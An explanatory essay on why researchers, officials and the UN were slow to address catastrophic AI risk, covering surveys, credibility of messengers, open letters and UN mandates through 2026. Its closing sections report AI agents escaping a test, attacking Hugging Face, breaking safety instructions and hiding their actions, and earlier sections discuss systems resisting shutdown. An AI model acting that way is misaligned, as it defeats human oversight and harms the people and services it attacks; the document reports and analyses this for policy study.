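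Gates then asked about two claims. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. The second was that they would have an incentive to prevent anyone from shutting them off. Slightly more than half of the 97 interviewees agreed with each claim at some point in the conversation. Those who disagreed with the first often said that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, that testing would catch it, or that humans aren't perfectly aligned with one another either. Those who disagreed with the second tended to say that nobody would design a system that way, or that people would supervise it. Some considered misuse or nuclear war more urgent, and Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period.

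These are mostly objections to the argument, and the interviewees had little reason to invent them, since they spoke privately to a stranger and shared their transcripts only anonymously, if at all. But people who agreed with the argument were little more likely to want to work on the problem. Among the 50 who answered both questions, 68 percent of those who accepted the claim about designers' intentions did not want to do alignment research, compared with 69 percent of those who did not accept it. Those who did not want to said they had other priorities, interests and skills, were not at the forefront of the relevant research, or would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Nearly all of the 13 who were potentially interested said they would have to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive.

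Even researchers who thought the danger real saw it as somebody else's job, which is roughly what the career explanation predicts. The evidence is limited, though, because Gates asked about alignment work less often when people had rejected the arguments, to spare them frustration, and one person coded most of the answers. The interviewees were also young, with a median age of about 30, and included 38 doctoral students but only three full professors, so the interviews are evidence mostly about people whose careers were at risk.

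Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who replied to a follow-up said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve had done something new in their work because of it. If an hour's discussion could have that effect on half of a nearly random group, many of them had probably not considered the argument closely before.

### Computer science

Computer scientists began to study catastrophic AI risk in small numbers after 2014, and in large numbers only once deep learning was in wide use. Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with practical faults such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. A leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety the same year. *AI Development for the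 Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) still called AI safety a "nascent research community". The field had regular workshops at the main conferences but no conference of its own.

Research on fairness, which deals with AI systems that treat some groups worse than others, also criticised the field's own products, yet it had its own conference from 2017. So computing did not punish every researcher who pointed out a danger. According to Andrus and colleagues, fairness research drew strength from a well-known journalistic investigation of software used in pretrial detention and from legal arguments that such systems might break anti-discrimination law. Reviewers can check a documented case, and researchers can measure it. Catastrophic risk offered nothing to check or measure, and Gates's interviewees had this gap in mind when they asked for examples from current systems.

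Publication counts confirm the late growth, though they depend heavily on how safety is defined. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two large databases on 1 November 2023, followed up citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidates down to 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed. Numbers had risen increasingly fast since 2016. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, using a much broader definition, counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, about 2 percent of all AI research. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that leading AI conferences accepted 992 papers on "responsible AI" in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, but that category includes privacy and fairness.

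Very little of this literature concerns catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed by type of risk, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as images with the wrong labels. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which includes work on whether an AI system will let people correct it. They took the breadth of the literature as a reason not to equate AI safety with existential risk. For the same reason, the growth in "AI safety" papers doesn't show when the field began responding to loss of control. Their count leaves out online forums and most unreviewed preprints. Much of the work on catastrophic risk appeared there, which suggests that little of it went through the channels that lead to academic jobs.

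By late 2025 the subject was no longer taboo. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* relays a report in *The Atlantic* from that year's NeurIPS in San Diego, where many researchers spoke in grand terms about the risks of AGI. The reporter complained that they paid too little attention to the technology's ordinary drawbacks.

### Philosophy

Philosophers had less excuse than others for neglecting the subject, since they need no laboratory and are used to thought experiments. Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had founded and few philosophers read. The first long treatment by a leading philosopher was David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers, already famous for his work on consciousness, argued that an intelligence explosion would follow, barring obstacles, if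 people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves by a method they could keep improving. He discussed ways to limit the danger, such as confining the machine to a simulated world and watching how it behaves. He remarked that most discussion had taken place outside universities and suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" was the reason.

The same journal published more than twenty responses in 2012, some of them hostile, but the general journals took longer to address the subject. One of the most developed critiques, David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, came out in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Thorstad argued that Chalmers and Bostrom had relied on implausible assumptions about growth. In his view, each round of self-improvement may yield less than the last, because good ideas tend to become harder to find, a single slow component can hold back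 a whole system, and hardware eventually meets physical limits.

Philosophers normally publish refutations of claims they think important and wrong. If the profession had examined the case for catastrophic AI risk and rejected it, many refutations should have appeared soon after 2010. Thorstad's critique appeared 14 years after Chalmers's paper, which suggests that most philosophers had not taken up the question.

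### Economics

Economists came to the subject by studying economic growth. In 2015 William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, circulated *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He asked whether computing might soon make growth accelerate without limit. He looked for signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near. The paper, published in a journal in 2021, is a serious test of whether AI would transform the economy, but it does not address the risk of AI killing people.

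In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford weighed economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and society can stop using it at any time. It should stop when a year of life becomes worth more than ten years' consumption, because the loss from a 1 percent risk of death then matches the gain from 10 percent growth. Jones assumed that a year of life was worth six years' consumption at the start. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, society reaches the threshold after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, society should stop within about five years.

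So the answer depends on how much a rich society still gains from becoming richer, which economists had studied for decades. Nothing in the model depended on ChatGPT, and someone could have written it in 2005. In a 2025 sequel, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones concluded that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year was justified under most of his assumptions, even for people who cared nothing about future generations.

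### Political science and international relations

Scholars of international relations had studied nuclear war since 1945, so they might have been expected to recognise another technology that could destroy its makers. But an early formal model of an AI race came from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, in 2013. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined that institute and in 2018 published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which set out questions about extreme risks for his discipline to answer. In the same year, Michael Horowitz wrote about AI in the *Texas National Security Review*, focusing mainly on its effect on the balance of power between states. In 2021, Nathan Sears argued that existential threats should be a central concern of international relations theory. Scholars in this field probably had more to tell governments about treaties and verification than those in the other three disciplines,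 but they had barely begun to study catastrophic AI risk when governments started asking.

### Disbelief, fear and inattention

Most tenured scholars said nothing about catastrophic AI risk, even though tenure exists so that scholars can say unpopular things. Some did speak, and *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) drew attention to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander that covered only full professors at good universities and respected scientists in industry. Chalmers, Nordhaus, Jones and Russell all had secure careers when they took up the subject. That fits the career explanation, since the people with the least to lose went first, although famous scholars are also more likely to be remembered as pioneers. But Krueger was a student, with more to lose, when he argued with Bengio, who had tenure and dismissed his warning.

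The later history of the three Turing laureates also points towards disbelief. Hinton and Bengio grew more worried after the release of ChatGPT, while LeCun said that current systems posed no catastrophic risk, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company, which explains when he spoke out but not why he had become worried. ChatGPT gave the three men new evidence, and they interpreted it differently. Nicholas Carlini, a well-known security researcher, similarly recalls in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he attended a dinner about the language model GPT-2 on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He thought there was no serious risk, so he was not hiding a private fear. He now says he was right about GPT-2 but for the wrong reasons.

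Anonymous answers from senior researchers would help to separate disbelief from fear, because a secure scholar answering in private has little to fear. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni ran an anonymous poll of fellows of the AAAI, the association behind the Asilomar panel. Of the 80 who answered, two thirds thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away and a quarter thought it would never come. Etzioni presented this as proof that experts saw no threat, but he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that he had not addressed Bostrom's actual argument. The poll is good evidence that eminent researchers sincerely thought superintelligence was remote, but it gives little reason to think they had considered the danger and found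 it small.

If researchers were afraid to speak, what they said in private should differ from what they said in public, and there are signs that it did. In the anonymous AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median estimate of the risk was the same in 2023 as in 2022. Between those surveys, in May 2023, many prominent researchers signed a public statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If private estimates hardly moved while public statements multiplied, researchers probably had less to fear from speaking out than before. But the signatories may have changed their minds more than the typical respondent did, as Bengio had. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio* (2023), an October interview, still listed "taboos among AI researchers" among its topics.

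Much of the testimony suggests that researchers had not formed a view of the risk, though explanations based on disbelief or fear both assume that they had. Krueger's colleagues had not thought about it, most of Gates's interviewees had never looked 50 years ahead, and Bengio avoided thinking about it. Career incentives probably mattered most long before researchers had an opinion to hide, by influencing which questions they spent time on. This would also explain the silence of tenured professors, who by then had spent twenty years learning which questions their field rewarded.

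Scientific training may have encouraged the same habit. Bengio cites a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, when Fermi thought there was about a 10 percent chance of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Scientists lose standing when they announce a discovery that turns out to be false, so academic careers reward Fermi's kind of caution, even though governments that consulted the disciplines about catastrophic AI risk needed Szilard's kind.

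Hiring records could test the career explanation more directly. A study could take doctoral students with similar early publications and compare how many won permanent posts among those who wrote about catastrophic risk before 2016 and those who did not. Grants could provide another test, because when private donors began to pay for AI safety research, doing it became less risky for a career while the evidence stayed the same. Any researchers who moved into the field for the money had therefore not been held back by disbelief.

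## The view that institutions judged the messengers

Because so few academics worked on catastrophic AI risk, governments heard about it mainly from people outside universities. A minister's office usually has nobody who can check whether a capable machine would resist correction, but it can look at credibility signals: who is giving the warning, what that person knows, and what they stand to gain or lose. On this explanation, institutions were slow because the people who first raised the danger had few such signals.

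### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

Suppose a listener thinks a possible danger has a 1 percent chance of being real. How much a warning should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. Take 10,000 possible dangers, of which 100 are real. If one speaker warns about all 10,000, 1 percent of the warnings are right and the listener has learned nothing. Another speaker warns about half of the real dangers and one in twenty of the imaginary ones, which makes 50 true warnings and 495 false ones. This speaker is ten times as likely to warn when the danger is real, so the listener should now think a danger they warn about has a 50 in 545 chance of being real, or about 9 percent.

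The same arithmetic works for other speakers and other starting points:

| How much likelier the speaker is to give the warning if it is true | Listener who starts at 1% | Listener who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 1% | 10% |
| 2 times | 2% | 18% |
| 10 times | 9% | 53% |
| 100 times | 50% | 92% |

A warning that goes against the speaker's own interest counts for more because it is less likely to be a false alarm. A consultant who sells protection against a danger has a reason to warn of it even if it doesn't exist, while an engineer who will lose a job for giving the same warning has no such incentive. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in 1966 that readers respond to this difference. A criminal hardly persuaded readers when he argued for more lenient courts, but he was as persuasive as a respectable official when he argued for stricter ones.

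Making a sacrifice to give a warning shows only that the speaker is sincere. Sincere people who know nothing about a subject are as likely to be alarmed by an imaginary danger as by a real one, so a listener also needs some sign that the speaker is in a position to know whether the danger is real.

### Why the early advocates scored badly

Yudkowsky had no degree and published mostly online, and one of his most widely read works was a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but in philosophy. The institute that Yudkowsky co-founded was funded by donors who shared its staff's fears, so an official could suspect that the staff had a financial interest in the warning. The AI researchers at Asilomar had the right credentials and had expressed scepticism, so an official who trusted credentials had to count their scepticism against the warning.

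Newspapers made things worse by illustrating the subject with pictures from the *Terminator* films. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such films help people imagine losing control of AI but leave them feeling that it belongs with superhero villains.

An unknown speaker has a further problem, because listeners also judge the speaker by the warning. Suppose an official sees an 80 percent chance that a stranger is careful and a 20 percent chance that the stranger is an alarmist who warns about everything. A careful stranger would warn about half of all real dangers but only one in a hundred imaginary ones. If the official again starts with a 1 percent estimate that the danger is real, the warning should raise that estimate to only about 3 percent and lower the official's confidence that the stranger is careful to about 6 percent. If the official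 had been certain that the stranger was careful, the same warning should have raised the estimate to about 34 percent.

Members of Congress still reason like this. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior Democrat who said that anyone bringing such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility".

Some advocates responded by leaving out what worried them most. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes how CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website, which made it look more institutional. About ten organisations also drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, because they feared officials would dismiss the whole letter if they disagreed with one. CeSIA declined to sign it. Officials who read only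 documents like this could not have learned which risks worried the drafters.

A few early authors did hold prominent positions. Joy was a chief scientist, Posner was a judge, and Martin Rees, who published *Our Final Century* in 2003, was Britain's Astronomer Royal. But all three wrote mostly about dangers other than AI, so the response to them is weak evidence of how institutions would have treated an eminent person who warned mainly about AI.

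### The letters and statements of 2014 to 2025

That test came in May 2014, when Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". Later that year Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk called AI probably our biggest existential threat and favoured some regulation. Hawking was perhaps the most famous scientist alive, and Musk ran two well-known technology companies. Officials still did very little, and in 2016 the White House council advised that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on policy.

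This counts against the view that institutions were waiting for more impressive messengers. Its defenders can reply that Hawking and Musk were impressive for achievements outside AI research. Of the four authors, only Russell worked on AI, and an official who asked what other AI researchers thought would have found most of them unworried.

The right specialists signed an open letter in January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind were among them. But they asked only for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. People who thought the danger imaginary could therefore sign the letter too. LeCun, for example, dismissed fears of extinction in 2023. An official could learn from the list of names who favoured more research, but almost nothing about who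 expected a catastrophe.

In March 2023 the same institute published a much more demanding letter, which called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Bengio and Russell signed, but so did Musk, who had registered his own AI company that month and was behind its competitors. No leading laboratory paused. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still thinks the idea "made little sense back then". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

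Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May 2023 was a stronger signal than either letter. He knew as much about neural networks as anyone, and until recently he had thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. His warning was more informative than a lifelong campaigner's because he had changed his mind. Leaving a job at 75 was a small sacrifice, but he made a larger one by damaging his own legacy when he told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work.

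Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a blunt 22-word statement signed by experts. It said that reducing the danger of human extinction by AI ought to be "a global priority", as it is for pandemics and nuclear war. The group's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Heaven, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, that the drafters wrote "extinction" because "existential risk" could mean different things to different people. Unlike the 2015 letter, the statement was hard to sign without believing in the danger. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the US congressman Ted Lieu and a former president of Estonia.

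Other experts were scornful. LeCun called such warnings "preposterously ridiculous", and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950. An official could not settle the question by credentials alone, because two Turing laureates were now on one side and the third, LeCun, was on the other.

Even so, officials responded to the statement faster than they had to Hawking. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. By then a co-founder of Anthropic had spoken at the UN Security Council. Von der Leyen's speech counts as a *mention* on the four levels, and it came within four months of the statement.

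Better messengers may not be the only reason institutions began to listen, because ChatGPT had also made the danger seem more likely to listeners before they heard the warnings. As the table above shows, if a speaker is ten times more likely to warn of a danger when it is real than when it isn't, the warning raises a listener's estimate of the danger from 1 percent to 9 percent, but a listener who starts at 10 percent ends above 50 percent. If Hinton had given his warning in 2014 and Hawking had given his in 2023, Hinton might have persuaded few officials and Hawking many.

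The last big statement before 2026, issued in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry. Most of the newcomers knew little about AI, but the range of signatories made it hard to dismiss the warning as the view of one party or profession.

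Long lists of names tend to impress people more than they should. If two speakers are each ten times more likely to warn of a danger when it is real than when it isn't, their warnings together should raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 1 percent to about 50 percent, but only if they reached their views separately. If the second signs because the first did, the second signature adds no evidence. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement but did not sign the later statement calling for a ban, and their absence was more informative than the length of the list. Signing in 2023 had committed their companies to nothing, whereas a ban would have stopped them from building what they were trying to build.

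### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic and wrote on 8 September 2026 that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which AI models absorb vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had inside knowledge, and he gave up his equity in Anthropic to speak.

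The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Solender reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Coxon was also due to testify before the New York City Council at its Speaker's request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

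However, a single resignation is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 5,000 people do this kind of work, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming wrongly convinced that it will end in disaster and resigning over it. Even if there is no danger, the chance that at least one of them resigns over this mistaken belief is over 99 percent.

The statements of Coxon's colleagues are therefore stronger evidence than his resignation. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI development. Their signatures are weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements would be, because these people talk to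 one another and some chose their employer for its concern about safety. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices.

Coxon was also not the first insider to make a sacrifice. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about $1.7 million. He got a lot of press coverage, and OpenAI changed its exit agreements, but Congress reacted far less than it did in 2026. This suggests that a costly warning from an insider is not enough to move legislators.

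On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly doing the work of building its successors, and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Musk and Altman publicly agreed with him within three hours, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was right (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

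It is harder to say whether these warnings went against the speakers' interests. Slower development could reduce the companies' sales, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But warning that a product might overpower humanity also makes it sound valuable, and limits on the whole industry may protect the companies already in front. In January, Amodei had warned of "civilization-level damage" in a 38-page essay, previewed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Quartz wrote that the essay also read as a "positioning statement". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno accused him of an "alarmist approach" after the September essay. Amodei himself mentions accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (using rules to keep out competitors).

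David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This is the right kind of test of their sincerity, because a company that did not believe its own warnings would not want to slow down.

The companies have partly met it. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees, and reported in November that they had started. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, though he has an interest in saying so. Altman put off OpenAI's share sale, saying that there was too much safety work to do, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"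 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Basu also describes a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, because investors can sue over one they left out. The warning is therefore closer to that of the speaker who warns about everything than to an admission against interest.

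Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen". A week after Coxon's post, no bill on the subject appeared close to becoming law, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump described it as "morally binding". The most credible warnings so far had helped to produce something like a *stated policy* within three weeks, but they had not led to any legal duty.

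Other causes could also explain the timing. Amodei had issued a warning in January, and Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development in June. Both had the same rank and nearly the same interests then as in September. In the meantime, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the congressional elections were now within two months.

### Separating the speaker from the message

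Experiments can hold events constant while changing the speaker. In a classic 1951 study, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles under different names. They told some students that an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and told others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, trusted sources persuaded a net 23 percent of readers and distrusted sources a net 7 percent. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument better than its source. If officials respond similarly, a distrusted messenger should not hold back a good argument for twenty years, provided that they read it.

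Experiments on AI have mostly varied the message rather than the messenger. In 2023 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff reported that, when they emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy, a story engaged them about as well as expert information did. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 members of the public. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. They also found that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter and the extinction statement, despite the famous signatories. The researchers' organisations campaign on AI, but this result would disappoint anyone who hoped that eminent signatories would rouse the public.

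A good test of whether governments judge the messenger would be to send officials the same warning about loss of control under the names of a Turing laureate, a company chief executive, a former employee and a campaigner, and count how many ask for a briefing in each case. The test would still not fully separate the messenger's influence from that of the evidence. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed because AI had improved faster than they expected, so governments that listened to them were also responding indirectly to evidence. Some of the delay blamed on unconvincing messengers was therefore the time that credible researchers took to change their minds.

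A simpler reason to doubt that institutions rejected the messengers is that many officials may have met hardly any. The head of CeSIA estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This is a guess, and his job is to arrange such conversations, but he also reports that senior people often told him an institution was "already covered" when, at most, one person had given one talk there in 2023.

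## The view that mandates left no room, and the record of the United Nations

Even an official who believed a warning from a credible messenger might have been unable to act on it, because most institutions decide in advance what their staff work on. On this view, bodies such as the United Nations were slow to deal with catastrophic AI risk because nobody had given them the job.

### How a mandate limits attention

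At the UN, work normally begins when member states adopt a resolution that asks the Secretary-General or an agency to do something. Officials estimate the cost, states approve the money, and managers assign staff. Someone who wants to study a danger that no resolution covers has no budget for it and can't easily defend the work if a government asks who authorised it.

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, some of them at the UN. One international civil servant said that the World Bank and the World Health Organization "are not incentivised to look at risk". The official said staff there think instead about their mandates from member states, the daily news, and rival agencies that might win "a bigger budget or a bigger mandate". The 16 interviewees, some found through personal contacts, were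 not a representative sample, and this official was talking about risk in general rather than AI.

A new subject also needs a government to sponsor it by drafting a resolution, negotiating over it and collecting supporters. That government uses up its diplomats' time and goodwill on something that benefits every other country just as much.

Large states can then narrow the assignment. The General Assembly can decide by majority vote, but the sponsors of a resolution on AI want the United States and China to accept it, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Sponsors therefore tend to drop whatever either government dislikes. In the Security Council, either country can veto a decision. The United States has further influence because its assessed share of the UN's regular budget is 22 percent. By September 2026 it had slashed its funding for the UN, as Slodkowski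 (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*.

### What UN bodies did with the subject before 2023

Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark warned of the risks of advanced AI at UN headquarters as early as 14 October 2015. They spoke at a meeting on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers held by Georgia's diplomatic mission and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). Within about two years, UNICRI had arranged to open a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, with Dutch support.

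UNICRI's job is crime and justice, however, and the centre's best-known work is about how police can use AI and how criminals and terrorists might misuse it. The institute had invited Bostrom to explain superintelligence, but it ended up mainly studying policing. The mandate explanation predicts this, although the centre also depends on donors and may have chosen subjects they would pay for.

Other agencies took up the parts of AI that matched their mandates. The International Telecommunication Union has held "AI for Good" summits since 2017, mostly about using the technology for development. UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture, got its member states to adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, with provisions on privacy, discrimination and human oversight. Neither agency had the job of asking whether people might lose control of AI altogether.

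Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library for discussion of existential risks. They found 97 mentions, of which 67 (69 percent) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 were about other dangers or existential risk in general. Boyd and Wilson concluded that these risks were getting too little attention, and urged member states to press for UN action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes.

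The pattern fits the mandate explanation, because nuclear weapons have been part of the UN's work since January 1946, when the General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. But the results of a search of this kind depend on vocabulary as well as concern, so it may miss documents that discuss a danger in other terms. It also can't identify the cause, because UN documents from before 2020 would contain little about extinction from AI whether staff had no mandate to write about it or governments thought the evidence too thin.

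Some UN offices had more freedom. The UN Development Programme included Ord (2020), *Existential risks to humanity*, in its *Human Development Report* for that year, though it is doubtful whether an essay by an outside philosopher counts as a mention by the institution itself. In 2023 UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, helped to produce a briefing note on hazards with "catastrophic or existential potential", and then a longer review that covered "unaligned" AI. UNDRR had help from two outside groups that specialise in such risks, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It needed no new resolution, because governments had agreed in 2015 that its work should cover technological hazards as well as natural ones. So at least one UN mandate allowed work on the subject for several years before the office took it up.

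### The autonomous weapons talks

The UN's longest-running talks on AI concern weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons, agreed to start discussing these autonomous weapons. The treaty covers only weapons, so the talks cannot address a general-purpose AI system that escapes its developer's control, however dangerous it is.

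Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. When the parties met in Geneva that November, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A proposal by seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, to open negotiations also failed. On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. "Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador said, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

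The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. If each party independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance of unanimous acceptance would be only 28 percent. In practice, small states rarely block a text alone, and the objections that mattered in Geneva came from major military powers.

These talks weaken the view that the UN failed to act because it lacked mandates. Diplomats working on autonomous weapons had a mandate, regular meetings and the Secretary-General's support for most of 13 years, but they produced no rules. The lack of a mandate can explain why the UN did not study loss of control, but states may refuse to regulate even when they have one.

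### From the first resolution to the Scientific Panel

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China's delegate said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks.

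The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and the US ambassador said it aimed at a shared approach to AI that would particularly support the UN's 2030 development goals (Dumas Clarion, 2024). The resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain". This limit probably helped the resolution pass without a vote, since no government had to discuss its armed forces. But the limit also separated civilian from military AI, although the same model can serve both a company and an army, and can escape the control of either.

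Guterres had appointed an advisory body of experts on his own authority in October 2023, without waiting for the Assembly. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel, a small AI office and a regular dialogue between governments. The experts also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce. They decided against recommending one at that stage, but thought states might need one if the risks became more serious.

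Guterres could appoint advisers himself, but he needed the agreement of member states to create the scientific panel. They endorsed the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, 22 months after the advisers had recommended creating it. The smaller group of governments at Bletchley waited 14 months for the full version of its scientific report. By this rough comparison, needing a mandate from the whole membership added about eight months.

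The Panel's mandate requires its annual reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and to leave out military AI, but the UN does not review or approve its findings. The July report covered seven areas, from economics to child safety, and its main warning was that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It gave governments a common starting point for their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which they held in Geneva a few days later.

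The first single-subject brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dealt with loss of control. It assessed the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of a system that had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let it do so. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It concluded that stopping this attack gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents.

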